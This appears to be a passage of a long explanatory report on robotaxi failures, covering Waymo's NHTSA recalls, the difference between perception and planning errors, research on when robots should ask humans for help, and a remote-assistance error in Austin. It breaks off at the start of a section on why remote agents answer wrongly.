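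TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) counted over 11,000 roadside units but found that only about 4% of vehicles had the matching radio in 2025. Carmakers have little reason to install the radio while most roads lack roadside units, and cities struggle to justify the units while so few cars can receive their messages. Differences between cities make this worse. By January 2026 China had drafted a standard for grading roadside equipment uniformly across the pilot cities, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

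### Pavements, lifts and warehouse floors

At a crossing, a pavement delivery robot has to read the pedestrian signal, which may show a different colour from the traffic light beside it. Where pedestrians must press a button to get a green signal, a robot without an arm needs a wireless link to the signal, another route or help from a passer-by. Marketplace reported that Seattle's emergency data system could one day alert pavement robots too.

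Inside buildings, robots without hands to press buttons often use software to operate lifts and doors. A hotel delivery robot can send the lift controller its current floor and destination, wait for a message that the doors are open, roll in and signal that it is aboard. Automatic doors can work in a similar way: the robot sends a request to the building's access system to open them. If the network fails or someone takes the lift out of service, the robot may be stranded on its floor even though its sensors and wheels still work.

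Some warehouse robots depend on markers even more heavily. Amazon's early shelf-carrying robots navigated by using a downward-facing camera to read square barcodes stuck to the floor. Each robot got its position from one barcode, then estimated its movement until it reached the next. A torn or dirty sticker could leave the robot without a reliable position estimate. This dependence is easier to manage than a robotaxi's reliance on traffic lights, because the warehouse operator controls both the robots and the floor and can send someone to replace the sticker.

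### Should robots rely on transmitted signals?

Supporters of connected roads argue that traffic lights should transmit their signals directly to cars, so that cars don't have to identify a light's colour from a distance. They also point to the limits of a car's own sensors, as China Daily reported in its coverage of the Chinese programme. Opponents argue that a car that needs equipped roads can work only where someone has paid for them. According to Caixin Global (2024), the United States and the European Union have concentrated on making the vehicle itself more capable, while China's government treats connected roads and more capable vehicles as complementary.

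Waymo says its cars match detailed maps with live sensor data instead of relying only on outside data such as GPS, whose signal can weaken. This lets the company start in a city without waiting for new roadside equipment, though it has to make and maintain the maps itself.

Neither radio messages nor cameras are clearly more secure. Someone could try to send a car a false radio message, but V2X systems use digital signatures to make forgery harder. A signature proves who sent a message, but not that its contents are right, so if a city repaints the lanes and forgets to update the layout message, its radio will broadcast the wrong layout with a valid signature. Cameras can be deceived too, and Zhao and colleagues list research that used printed patches to attack traffic-light detectors.

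The stronger objection is that one failure can disable several signals at once. A power cut can shut off traffic lights and any roadside radio beside them that lacks backup power. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that if a local outage also took down all wireless communications, Waymo's cars could not receive remote assistance either. Transmitted signals are therefore most useful as a check on what a car's cameras see, and the car still needs a safe way through the junction when no message arrives.

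## Do the failures lie in perception or in planning?

A robotaxi may drive through a row of cones because it failed to detect them, or because it detected them and drove through anyway. The failure was in perception if the software would have chosen the right action given a correct description of the scene just before the error, and in planning if it would have made the same mistake anyway.

An engineer with the car's logs can test whether perception or planning failed by correcting the recorded description of the scene, replaying it to the planning software in a simulator and watching what the car does. Everyone else has to rely on the company's written account of the incident.

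In this test, "description" means an account of what is present at that moment, such as a bus, its lights and its stop arm. Forecasts of what other road users will do next count as planning, because the software works them out from the description. Some engineers would count them as perception, which would change how the school-bus recall below is classified. A planning failure also doesn't rule out a perception failure, since software can misread a scene that it would have mishandled even if it had read it correctly.

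Whether a failure lies in perception or in planning affects which kind of outside help can work. If a car hasn't detected that a lane is closed, a remote agent can supply that information. The same information won't help if the car had already detected the closure but its planner gave something else higher priority.

### Six Waymo recalls

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a Part 573 report with NHTSA. Waymo owns its robotaxis and carries out recalls by updating their software or tightening their operating limits, so no one has to take a car to a garage. The company reported six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026.

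| Recall | Reported | Vehicles | Events | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates (25E-034) | 12 May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions | Software, installed by 26 December 2024 |
| School buses (25E084) | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software, installed by 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads (26E026) | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | One car | Operating limits from 20 April 2026; final remedy still pending in May |
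| Freeway work zones (26E035) | 12 June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries | Software, installed by 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries | No freeway driving; final remedy pending |
| Manual traffic control | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | At least one collision | Software, installed by 6 November 2026 |

The vehicle counts include every car that ran the software, whether or not it misbehaved. For example, an incident involving one car in a flood led to a recall of 3,791 cars.

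Press reports disagree on some of these figures, mostly because each recall has several dates. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) dates Waymo's work-zone report 12 June. The public versions of Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) are dated 17 June and 2 July, and only the later one describes the finished remedy. For the November recalls, The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes a press report of 3,871 vehicles, but that is the June figure. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488, based on the new filings.

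### Cars that stopped for a school bus and then left

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, then drove on before the bus driver had switched off the lights or folded the arm away. In the first known case, on 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. The 12 citations followed between 25 September and 14 November. None of the cars hit anyone.

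These cars had evidently recognised the bus and its signals, because they were yielding to it. The problem came from a feature meant to stop Waymo's cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. Using the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a waiting car was in the bus's way and should move.

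By this test, planning failed. The software's description of the scene included a bus, flashing lights and an extended arm, and the software still chose to go. It ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus, until Waymo's remedy changed that ranking. The old ranking was wrong whether or not the software correctly predicted what the bus would do, because a car that really is blocking a school bus must still wait for the arm to retract. Someone who counts prediction as part of perception could fairly say that a perception error set off the fault. The feature had caused no such trouble before August, and the cars would have stayed still if the software had correctly predicted that the bus would not move until the children were clear.

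Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. The fix does not seem to have ended the problem. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for finishing the installation.

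The fix may have been incomplete, but cars can also pass school buses for unrelated reasons. In Austin in January 2026, a remote agent wrongly told a car that a school bus's signals were off. The car lacked correct information about the signals, so no change to how it ranked its rules would have helped. A regulator's count of illegal passes will combine both kinds of failure.

### A flood that the car detected

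On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026), a Reuters story in Insurance Journal, places the event in San Antonio. The car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo describes the defect in only one sentence, which says that on faster roads its cars may slow but not stop when they detect a lane that is potentially too flooded to drive through.

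This looks like another planning failure, although the word "potentially" complicates it. A car's sensors detect the surface of water much more easily than its depth. The software might well have stopped if it had received definite information that the water was too deep, and nothing in the filing rules that out. In that case, this would count as a perception failure under a strict application of the test.

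That verdict seems wrong. "This may be too deep to cross" was an accurate description given the information available to the car, and a careful driver would stop on that information alone. Perception software works correctly when it reports justified uncertainty, and planning software has to respond sensibly to it. So the test works better if "a correct description" means the best one that the evidence supports, including its uncertainty.

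On the day of the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This interim remedy changed neither the software's perception nor its planning. It can work well when the forecast is accurate, but it makes the cars dependent on the forecast. NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report because the first one did not include a final remedy.

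### Thirteen cars in freeway work zones

The work-zone recall covers two groups of events that probably had different causes. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered planned work zones. Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the signs, which appears to be a perception failure. But a map or a work-zone data feed can include planned closures like these, so the cars could have had correct information about them without reading the signs.

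On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into freeway lanes where crews were working. Waymo said its software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" had failed to recognise the work zone. The first would be a planning failure, in which a car detected that the lane was closed but entered it to avoid something it rated as worse. The second would be a perception failure, in which a car treated the gap between two cones as open road. Waymo did not say which explanation applies to which car, or what the other hazards were, so nobody outside the company can tell which cars failed in which way.

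Insurance Journal linked all the incidents in both states to missed ramp-closure signs, but Waymo gave that cause only for Phoenix. A reader of the news story would think the whole recall concerned a perception problem.

The remedy treats the problem as one of both perception and planning. Waymo's new software recognises freeway work zones better and ranks them higher against other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a work zone, whereas the flooded car had no such response to doubt. Waymo also improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in work zones and gave remote agents more ways to help a car that has entered one. The filing does not explain the change for emergency vehicles, but *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) recounts how a couple in San Francisco rode through a work zone at speed in May while police chased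 their robotaxi.

Waymo had already restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events, but it lifted the restriction after putting some mitigations in place, and the Bay Area entries followed. Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, sees the same pattern in the flood and school-bus recalls, where a quick fix was followed by further incidents and a recall. He argues that a company with safety as its top priority would have started investigating after the first car on 11 April.

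The test suggests one reason quick fixes disappoint. Better awareness of planned ramp closures won't stop a car that correctly detects the cones but drives between them to avoid something else. If Waymo's engineers assumed the Phoenix events were the whole problem, they would have fixed only the smaller part of it. The filing is too short to show whether they made that assumption.

### The same fault in the autumn

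By 29 June every driverless Waymo car had the new software. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times, Rivers reported. On 6 November the company released an update to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones.

Wilkins quotes the stated cause as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the words to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, but his link leads to the recall report. "Improperly recognizing" suggests a perception failure. "Failing to avoid" could mean a separate planning fault, or it could just describe the result of not recognising a closure. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It had stopped all freeway driving by the time it filed, after California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways.

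Another freeway incident from the same week does not fit the test well. The California Highway Patrol sometimes slows traffic with a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. A Waymo car caught behind one tried to get by and briefly drove on the shoulder. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan admits that the manoeuvre confused him too the first time he saw it, but he slowed down and stayed back.

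Whether perception or planning failed in that case depends on what counts as a correct description. If it was "a police car ahead, lights on, changing lanes repeatedly", the robotaxi may have had it and planned badly. If it was "an officer is holding back all the traffic", the robotaxi probably lacked it, and perception failed. Both descriptions fit the same physical facts, but the second adds what they mean, and the test doesn't determine which half of the software should work that out. Hogan thinks this social side of driving was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis, and much of the infrastructure signalling done by people, such as waves and hand signals, has the same problem.

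### People the car could no longer see

The second November recall concerns junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that the recall followed a collision involving a Waymo car. The car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. According to Rivers, the fault was that cars did not stay stopped for hand signals.

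An officer's order to stop still applies when a van drives between the officer and the car, so the software has to keep track of both the officer and the order while the officer is out of view. Engineers usually treat tracking a hidden object as part of perception, but keeping track of a hidden officer's instruction sounds more like planning. The published accounts don't establish whether the car lost track of the officer or kept track of the officer but dropped the order.

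The same weakness was central to a much worse accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed its robotaxi service. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

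Cruise explained the second movement in a recall report that November, which covered 950 vehicles. The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so it followed its rule for such collisions, which was to pull out of traffic, when the car should have stayed where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that one of the car's side cameras had the woman's legs in view but that the software did not keep tracking her.

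By the test, perception failed, because software with a correct description (a frontal impact and a person under the car) would presumably have stayed still. But the rule deserves some of the blame. The car had been tracking a pedestrian, had then hit something and could no longer account for her. Anyone in that position should assume the worst and not move. As with the flood, the software could have taken the gaps in its description into account, but the plan did not allow for them. The manoeuvre, pulling out of traffic, is a normal way to reach a minimal risk condition after a minor bump.

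### What the filings leave out

The federal form has a box for the cause of a defect. Waymo left it blank in the school-bus, flood and work-zone reports, and entered "NR", for "not reported", in the report on chains and gates. The available information about causes comes from a few sentences elsewhere on the forms.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) shows that those sentences can leave the question open. Its cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. The company attributed the collisions to how the software had detected the object or how it had responded to the detection, which covers both perception and planning. A thin chain across a driveway is hard for sensors to detect, which makes perception the likelier cause, but several of the collisions may have involved a swinging gate, which is large.

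Two older Waymo recalls, from 2024, were more specific and show how many steps between perception and planning can go wrong. In one, two cars hit the same pickup truck while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle, because the software had mispredicted the pickup's movement. In the other, a car in Phoenix drove into a wooden utility pole. It had detected the pole, but the software had given it a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. Such a score is part of the software's description of an object, but its only purpose is to guide planning.

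These verdicts don't establish whether planning or perception causes most failures. Recalls over-represent cars that went when they should have stopped, because those cars frighten people and attract citations. A car that stops for a harmless plastic bag has also failed, but that failure is more likely to lead to a request for remote help than a recall.

### What Motional's percentages can show

The only detailed public figures on the causes of such requests are those Motional gave Senator Markey, in the same file as Interiano's letter. The share of Motional's requests that were about unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by March 2026.

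Without totals, those shares don't show whether interactions became more or less frequent. Suppose that in 2022 Motional's cars had 100 interactions per 1,000 miles, 90 of them about obstacles. If the number about everything else stayed at 10 and the obstacle share fell to 6%, the total would now be just under 11, a drop of almost 90%. But the share would also be 6% if obstacle interactions had stayed at 90 and the total had risen to 1,500.

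The second case is far-fetched. Because 90% is fifteen times 6%, obstacle requests per mile must have fallen unless total requests per mile rose at least fifteenfold. So Motional's cars very probably need less help with obstacles than they did. Requests of other kinds could still have increased. A company can also shift the shares by driving on different streets, sorting requests into different categories or changing the level of uncertainty at which a car requests help.

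Motional said that better lane changing and avoidance caused the drop. If so, many of the 2022 requests came from cars that had detected the obstacle but had no good way round it, which makes those requests planning failures. A remote agent could not have helped those cars just by naming the object. The category records what was in the road but not why the car needed help, so it can't be used to confirm this.

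### Software with no clear boundary

The test assumes that there is a description to correct. A modular system has one, because its perception software produces a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels, and its planning software works from that list. An end-to-end system is a neural network, or several trained as one, that takes in sensor data and outputs a path. Developers train it largely by comparing its paths with those of good drivers, and they don't have to specify what the numbers inside it represent. If a car with such a system passes a stopped school bus, there may be no entry for the stop arm that an engineer could correct.

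Waymo's current design lies in between. In December 2025 the company wrote that it trains its driving model end to end, with learned numerical codes passing between the parts, but that the model also produces an explicit list of objects and road features for checking its output. An engineer could look for the stop arm in that list, but finding it there would not prove that the planning part had used it, because the path may depend on the codes instead.

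Researchers have run a similar test on learned systems from outside. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* added a separate detector to driving agents built on large language models. The detector wrote the state of nearby lights and signs into the model's text input. In simulation, driving scores rose by up to 14% for one agent and 7% for another, and both broke fewer light and sign rules. The decision-making part had not changed, but it had a better description of the scene, which suggests that some of the earlier failures were failures of perception. However, the original agent may have detected the red light in its camera images and given it too little weight, in which case the added text worked as a reminder.

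Some newer models write out their reasoning before they plan. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether that text affects the driving by leaving out different parts of the models' material and comparing the results. The planned paths got only slightly worse without the written reasoning, but much worse without the data on the car's own motion and its route. A sentence about a stop arm in such a model's output is therefore weak evidence that the stop arm influenced the path.

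An investigator can still test a fully end-to-end car by changing the scene in a simulator, for example by making the stop arm larger or lighting it better. If the car then waits, the network had trouble picking out the original arm. If it drives past every version, it may be unable to detect stop arms, or it may detect them but never have learned to wait, and she cannot determine which from its behaviour alone.

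## How does a robot decide that it needs help?

A remote agent can correct a robotaxi that has misread a scene only if something triggers a request for help. Waymo's agents do not monitor its cars, so the software usually has to detect when it needs help.

### What sets off a request

The most obvious reason for a robot to ask for help is low confidence in what it perceives. Perception software usually gives each label it considers a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.6 for "left lane closed" and 0.4 for "right lane closed". Developers can have the car request help whenever its highest score is below a set threshold.

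A car may also have a clear description of the scene and still find no acceptable plan. Planning software typically generates many possible paths and discards those that come too close to something or break a traffic rule. If a lorry blocks the lane and every path round it would cross a solid line, the software discards them all.

The car also requests help if it has made no progress for a set time, whatever the cause. This timer catches problems that neither check detects, such as when the software mistakes a parked van for the end of a queue and keeps waiting behind it. The limit must be long enough to avoid needless requests but short enough that the car doesn't block the street for long.

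Robots make other requests because a fixed rule requires them to, as with May Mobility's requests for approval and Waymo's checks at traffic lights that are out. Waymo's cars also ask an agent to confirm a suspected collision, but they pull over whether or not they get an answer, according to the company's letter in the file that begins with Interiano's letter.

Passengers can call for help even when the software hasn't detected a problem. Tesla's passengers can speak to a remote operator through the car, for example to report that it has circled the same block three times. A driverless truck has no passenger to report such problems.

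None of the seven companies told Senator Markey what confidence levels or time limits trigger a request for help, and Waymo listed its system boundaries among its trade secrets. The best public evidence on how to set these thresholds comes from research on other robots, mostly arms that move objects around a table.

### When is a question worth its cost?

A robot should ask when the errors that a question prevents would cost more than the question itself. Let p be the robot's chance of error if it acts alone, and q the chance of error if it follows a helper's answer. Acting alone has an expected cost of p × C(error). Asking costs C(asking) and still leaves an expected cost of q × C(error). So asking is the better choice when

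(p − q) × C(error) > C(asking)

Suppose a robot is wrong 2% of the time (p = 0.02), its helper is wrong 0.5% of the time (q = 0.005), and each error causes a loss of 1,000 units. Asking the helper then reduces the expected loss from errors by (0.02 − 0.005) × 1,000 = 15 units. The robot should ask if the request itself causes a loss of 5 units, but not if it causes a loss of 20, which could happen when helpers are overloaded and every new request delays the others.

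In this example the robot should ask even though it is right 98% of the time, because the consequences of an error are so serious. That may be why Waymo's cars send requests in situations where they could proceed with confidence. The helper must also be more reliable than the robot. If q rose to 0.02, the helper's answer would be of no benefit, however easy it was to get.

A trigger that always requires confirmation doesn't account for the delay or the work each request creates for operators. This is one reason Waymo's checks at dark traffic signals caused trouble during the San Francisco power cut, when its remote agents fell behind.

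Helpers can also give useless answers. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) includes this possibility in a version of the rule for a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task. The arm can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person first. The right repair carries a penalty of 1 unit, a wrong one carries 11 including the eventual right repair, and a question carries 3. The simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a vague reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time.

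With these numbers, the arm should ask if its diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. At 40%, the expected cost is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. At 80%, it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. The threshold rises to 82% if a question costs 1 and falls to 24% if it costs 6. If a question costs 10, the arm should never ask. A robot with a fixed confidence threshold will therefore ask too much or too little whenever a change in its helpers' workload changes the cost of a question.

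### A robot that asked visitors where it was

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University measured this trade-off long before there were commercial robotaxis. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes CoBot, a wheeled robot that led visitors to meetings in an office building. CoBot had no arms, so it always asked a person to open doors or pick up cups of coffee. It needed help finding its way only sometimes. It estimated its position from Wi-Fi signals, and when it got lost, a visitor could correct it by clicking on a map.

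The robot's software kept many guesses about its position at once. It could detect trouble when the guesses had a spread of more than two metres, or when they implied different next moves, such as turning or carrying on. The researchers tried four rules for when to ask for help, on a route of about 800 metres with twelve meetings.

| When CoBot asked | Questions | Driving time (s) | Waiting for help (s) | Driving plus waiting (s) |
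|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1,666 | 0 | 1,666 |
| Guesses widely scattered | 25 | 1,523 | 200 | 1,723 |
| Guesses imply different moves | 38 | 1,495 | 304 | 1,799 |
| Either sign | 62 | 1,511 | 496 | 2,007 |
| Both signs together | 8 | 1,547 | 64 | 1,611 |

Under three of the four rules, CoBot took longer than when it never asked. Each question made it wait about 8 seconds. When CoBot asked at either sign of trouble, each question saved an average of 2.5 seconds of driving, so most were probably not worth asking. When it asked only if both signs were present, each question saved about 15 seconds. The overall gain was still small, at 39 seconds once stops for replanning are included.

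Requiring both signs worked because CoBot then ignored uncertainty that didn't affect its next move. In a long corridor the robot may not know its position to within several metres, but every guess leads it to keep going. Under this rule CoBot asked no questions in corridors, compared with 16 when scattered guesses alone were enough to prompt a question. A robotaxi could likewise skip asking whether an object ahead is a box or a bin if it would steer round either.

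Five real visitors then tried the robot. Four thought it asked too many questions, but four would use it again, and the fifth said he would too if it asked less. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) warned in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* that robots may also annoy people by asking at the wrong moment.

### Setting a threshold from past cases

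Both the cost rule and CoBot's rules need a reliable measure of uncertainty. When a language model gives options a confidence of 0.9, far more than one in ten of them may be wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addressed this problem with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from a model's record on past cases. Their system, KnowNo, was an early and influential attempt to make robots that plan with language models ask for help at the right time.

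Developers start with calibration cases for which they know the right answer, and record how much confidence the model gave that answer in each case. If they have 400 cases and want the right answer to meet the cut-off at least 85% of the time, they choose the highest cut-off that the right answer met in at least 341 of them. (That is 85% of 401, rounded up, which allows for the limited number of cases.) The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because developers base the cut-off on the model's results in these cases.

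In a new case, the robot keeps every option that scores at or above the cut-off. It acts if exactly one remains and asks for help otherwise. For example, someone might tell a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are three on the counter. The model scores the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal one 0.30 and the ceramic one 0.15. With a cut-off of 0.20, the plastic and metal bowls remain, so the robot asks which to use. If the scores had been 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, it would have picked up the plastic bowl without asking.

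The method guarantees that the options it keeps will include the right one in at least the chosen share of new cases, here 85%. If the helper always picks the right option and the robot can carry it out, the robot completes at least 85% of its tasks. Ren and colleagues tightened the cut-off slightly to allow for an unlucky set of calibration cases.

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same mix of situations as the calibration cases. If the cut-off was calibrated on ordinary streets, the guarantee would not hold in a city-wide power cut, when a robotaxi most needs to judge its limits well. The guarantee also applies only to the average across all tasks, so a robot could fail at every task of one rare kind and still meet its overall target.

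An 85% success rate would be far too low for driving. To meet a much stricter target, such as keeping the right option in all but 1 in 100,000 cases, developers would need about 100,000 calibration cases. With fewer, the method would have to keep every option, and the car would always ask for help. A large robotaxi fleet could probably collect that many cases, but making sure they resemble the next unusual junction would be much harder.

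### How well did KnowNo work?

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, but the language model's instructions included only some of those tastes. The arm succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, against a target of 75%, but it asked for help in 92% of them. When it never asked, it succeeded in 38%. With the comparison method, which adds options in order of confidence, highest first, until their confidences reach a set total, the arm asked in every trial and succeeded in 72%.

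In a second test, a mobile robot in an office kitchen was given instructions such as to throw "it" away when one of two items was rotten. The robot asked for help in 67% of trials; with the comparison method, it asked in 81%. It chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the arm could not always pick up the right object.

These high rates of asking partly reflect the tests, since the researchers made the instructions ambiguous on purpose. They also show that a robot can be guaranteed to succeed and still depend heavily on people. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last options in a list, the system still met its target for choosing correct plans by asking for help in 86% of cases. A robot with poor judgement can meet any target this way if its helpers have enough time.

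### Newer methods

KnowNo assumed that the robot could carry out whatever it chose. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) dropped that assumption. Its system generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. A model that handles both images and text then picks the ones that match the instruction, or "none of the above". If several options survive the conformal cut-off, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" survives, it asks a person to take over the arm and show it what to do.

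The two kinds of help require very different amounts of human effort. With the new system, people had to help during about 6% of the robot's steps in a cup-moving task, compared with 10% when a person watched and chose when to intervene, and 16% when disagreement between several versions of the control software triggered the request. The comparison somewhat favors the new system, because a clarifying question counted as a single step, however long the person took to answer.

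They also found that a narrow set of options can make a model overconfident. For example, if someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten proposed movements use the right-hand hole, the model tends to approve one of them and overlook the chance that the person is left-handed. They reduced this overconfidence by having the model list what the person might mean before it looked at the movements. Simply telling the model to reason step by step made it underconfident, and in some tests the robot asked for clarification almost every time.

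A newer approach sets the threshold based on whether the whole task succeeds. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. They trained an extra component to estimate how far each movement would differ from an expert's. They ran complete practice tasks at many different thresholds, kept the thresholds with convincingly few failures, and chose the one that required the least help.

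The system reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 simulated settings. With one of the three models, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%, but the robot asked for help at 49% of its decision points. Asking equally often at random raised success to only 65.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing when to ask. The "expert" it asked was another trained program, and human helpers would probably be slower and less consistent.

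Liu and colleagues recalibrate the threshold each time the robot adds corrections to its memory, because the additions change both its movements and its uncertainty estimates. A robotaxi would have the same problem after a software update, since a threshold that suited the old version may be too strict or too lax for the new one.

Conformal prediction may not be the best tool for robots that act continuously. *INSIGHT*, a 2025 study of the same type of model, treats conformal prediction mainly as a useful baseline and argues for methods designed for long sequences of actions. The study used a second network to track how uncertain the model was about each small piece of its output over time.

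### Robots that are wrong and do not ask

A robot that asks for help too often wastes its helpers' time, but the company can count the requests and adjust the threshold for asking. When the robot is wrong but confident, it sends no request, so a remote worker has no chance to correct it. The first sign may be a traffic citation or a crash. Some of the Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes may have made this kind of error.

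The cost rule cannot prevent this, because it requires the robot's true chance of error and the software has only an estimate. Suppose the true chance is 30% but the software estimates 0.1%. With the earlier values for the helper and the cost of an error, asking is worth 295 units, but the software calculates −4, so the robot proceeds without asking. Reducing the cost of a question to zero would not change this, since the software would still calculate that asking is not worthwhile.

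Conformal prediction limits how often the right option is missing from the robot's shortlist, but in some of these failures the robot is confidently wrong. If only one wrong option is left on the list, the robot acts on it without asking for help, whereas if two or more are left, it asks and the person can stop it.

Pathak and Krishna found that a model's estimate of its own confidence can be poor. They showed six openly available models images of failed tasks and asked each to rate its confidence in its diagnosis. One gave a rating of 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp. Another gave 100 every time, even when its diagnosis was that the cause "cannot be determined". The order of the answer options also affected the diagnoses. In three of six combinations of model and failure type, moving "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the start cut its use from at least 78% to at most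 6%.

The penalty for asking a question also had little effect on how often the models asked. Three asked every time, whether the penalty was 1 unit or 10, while another asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the penalty was low. These were fairly small models in a simulator, with about 35 test cases for each type of failure, so the results don't show how the best current models or robotaxis behave. But the results are a good reason not to use a model's stated confidence to decide when a robot should ask for help. Pathak and Krishna recommend using the model's measured accuracy on similar cases instead.

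Asking a language model the same question repeatedly and checking whether its answers agree is not a reliable way to decide whether a robot needs help. Ren and colleagues asked their model each question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt. In some cases it never chose the right option, so the agreement between its answers was misleading.

A different sensor can be more useful. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, a small program trained on the images identified the cause of a failed grasp 55% of the time, while one trained on force readings from the arm identified it 99% of the time. When the six models were given the force readings as text, four did better than always guessing the most common cause. None had done so from images alone. A robotaxi could similarly request help when its cameras conflict with a map or work-zone feed, even if its perception software reports high confidence.

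Fixed rules and riders' calls also help, because they don't depend on the software's confidence in its plan. But a rule about dark traffic lights works only if the car detects that a light is dark, and a rider has to notice an error in time.

The problem also makes falling request rates hard to interpret. Waymo told Markey that improvements to its software had substantially reduced its requests per mile. Better driving would reduce requests, but so would software that became more confident without becoming more accurate. To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know how often cars made mistakes without asking for help, and none of the seven companies gave Markey that figure.

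## Can the remote operator get it wrong?

A robotaxi that asks for help at the right moment can still get a wrong answer from its remote operator. In the best-documented case, in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car asked about a school bus, received a wrong answer and drove past the bus.

### A school bus in Austin

The NTSB published a preliminary account that March. At about 7:55 a.m. a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended towards the middle of the road. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way. Events then went as follows:

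1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the other westbound lane, between the bus and the Waymo car.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus in the right eastbound lane, on the Waymo car's far side.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

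Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

The Reuters story *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) says that the passing cars prompted the Waymo car's question. The NTSB gives the order of events but does not say that one caused the other. If Shepardson is right, the car had correctly decided to stop and became uncertain only when other drivers broke the law.

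The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". Its account does not include what was on the agent's screen, how long the agent looked, or how the car's software was interpreting the bus when the answer arrived. The NTSB also mentions that another Waymo car passed a school bus on a route for pupils with special needs in Austin two days later, but does not say whether an agent was involved.

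The account was still marked preliminary in September 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, putting it in 2027 at the earliest, and warned against guessing the root cause before then. NHTSA may report sooner, since its inquiry into Waymo's school-bus recall, opened in November, will also look at causes (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

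### Why an agent might answer wrongly

Several known weaknesses of remote operation could lead to an error like the one in Austin. None is an established cause of it, though some fit the known facts better than others.

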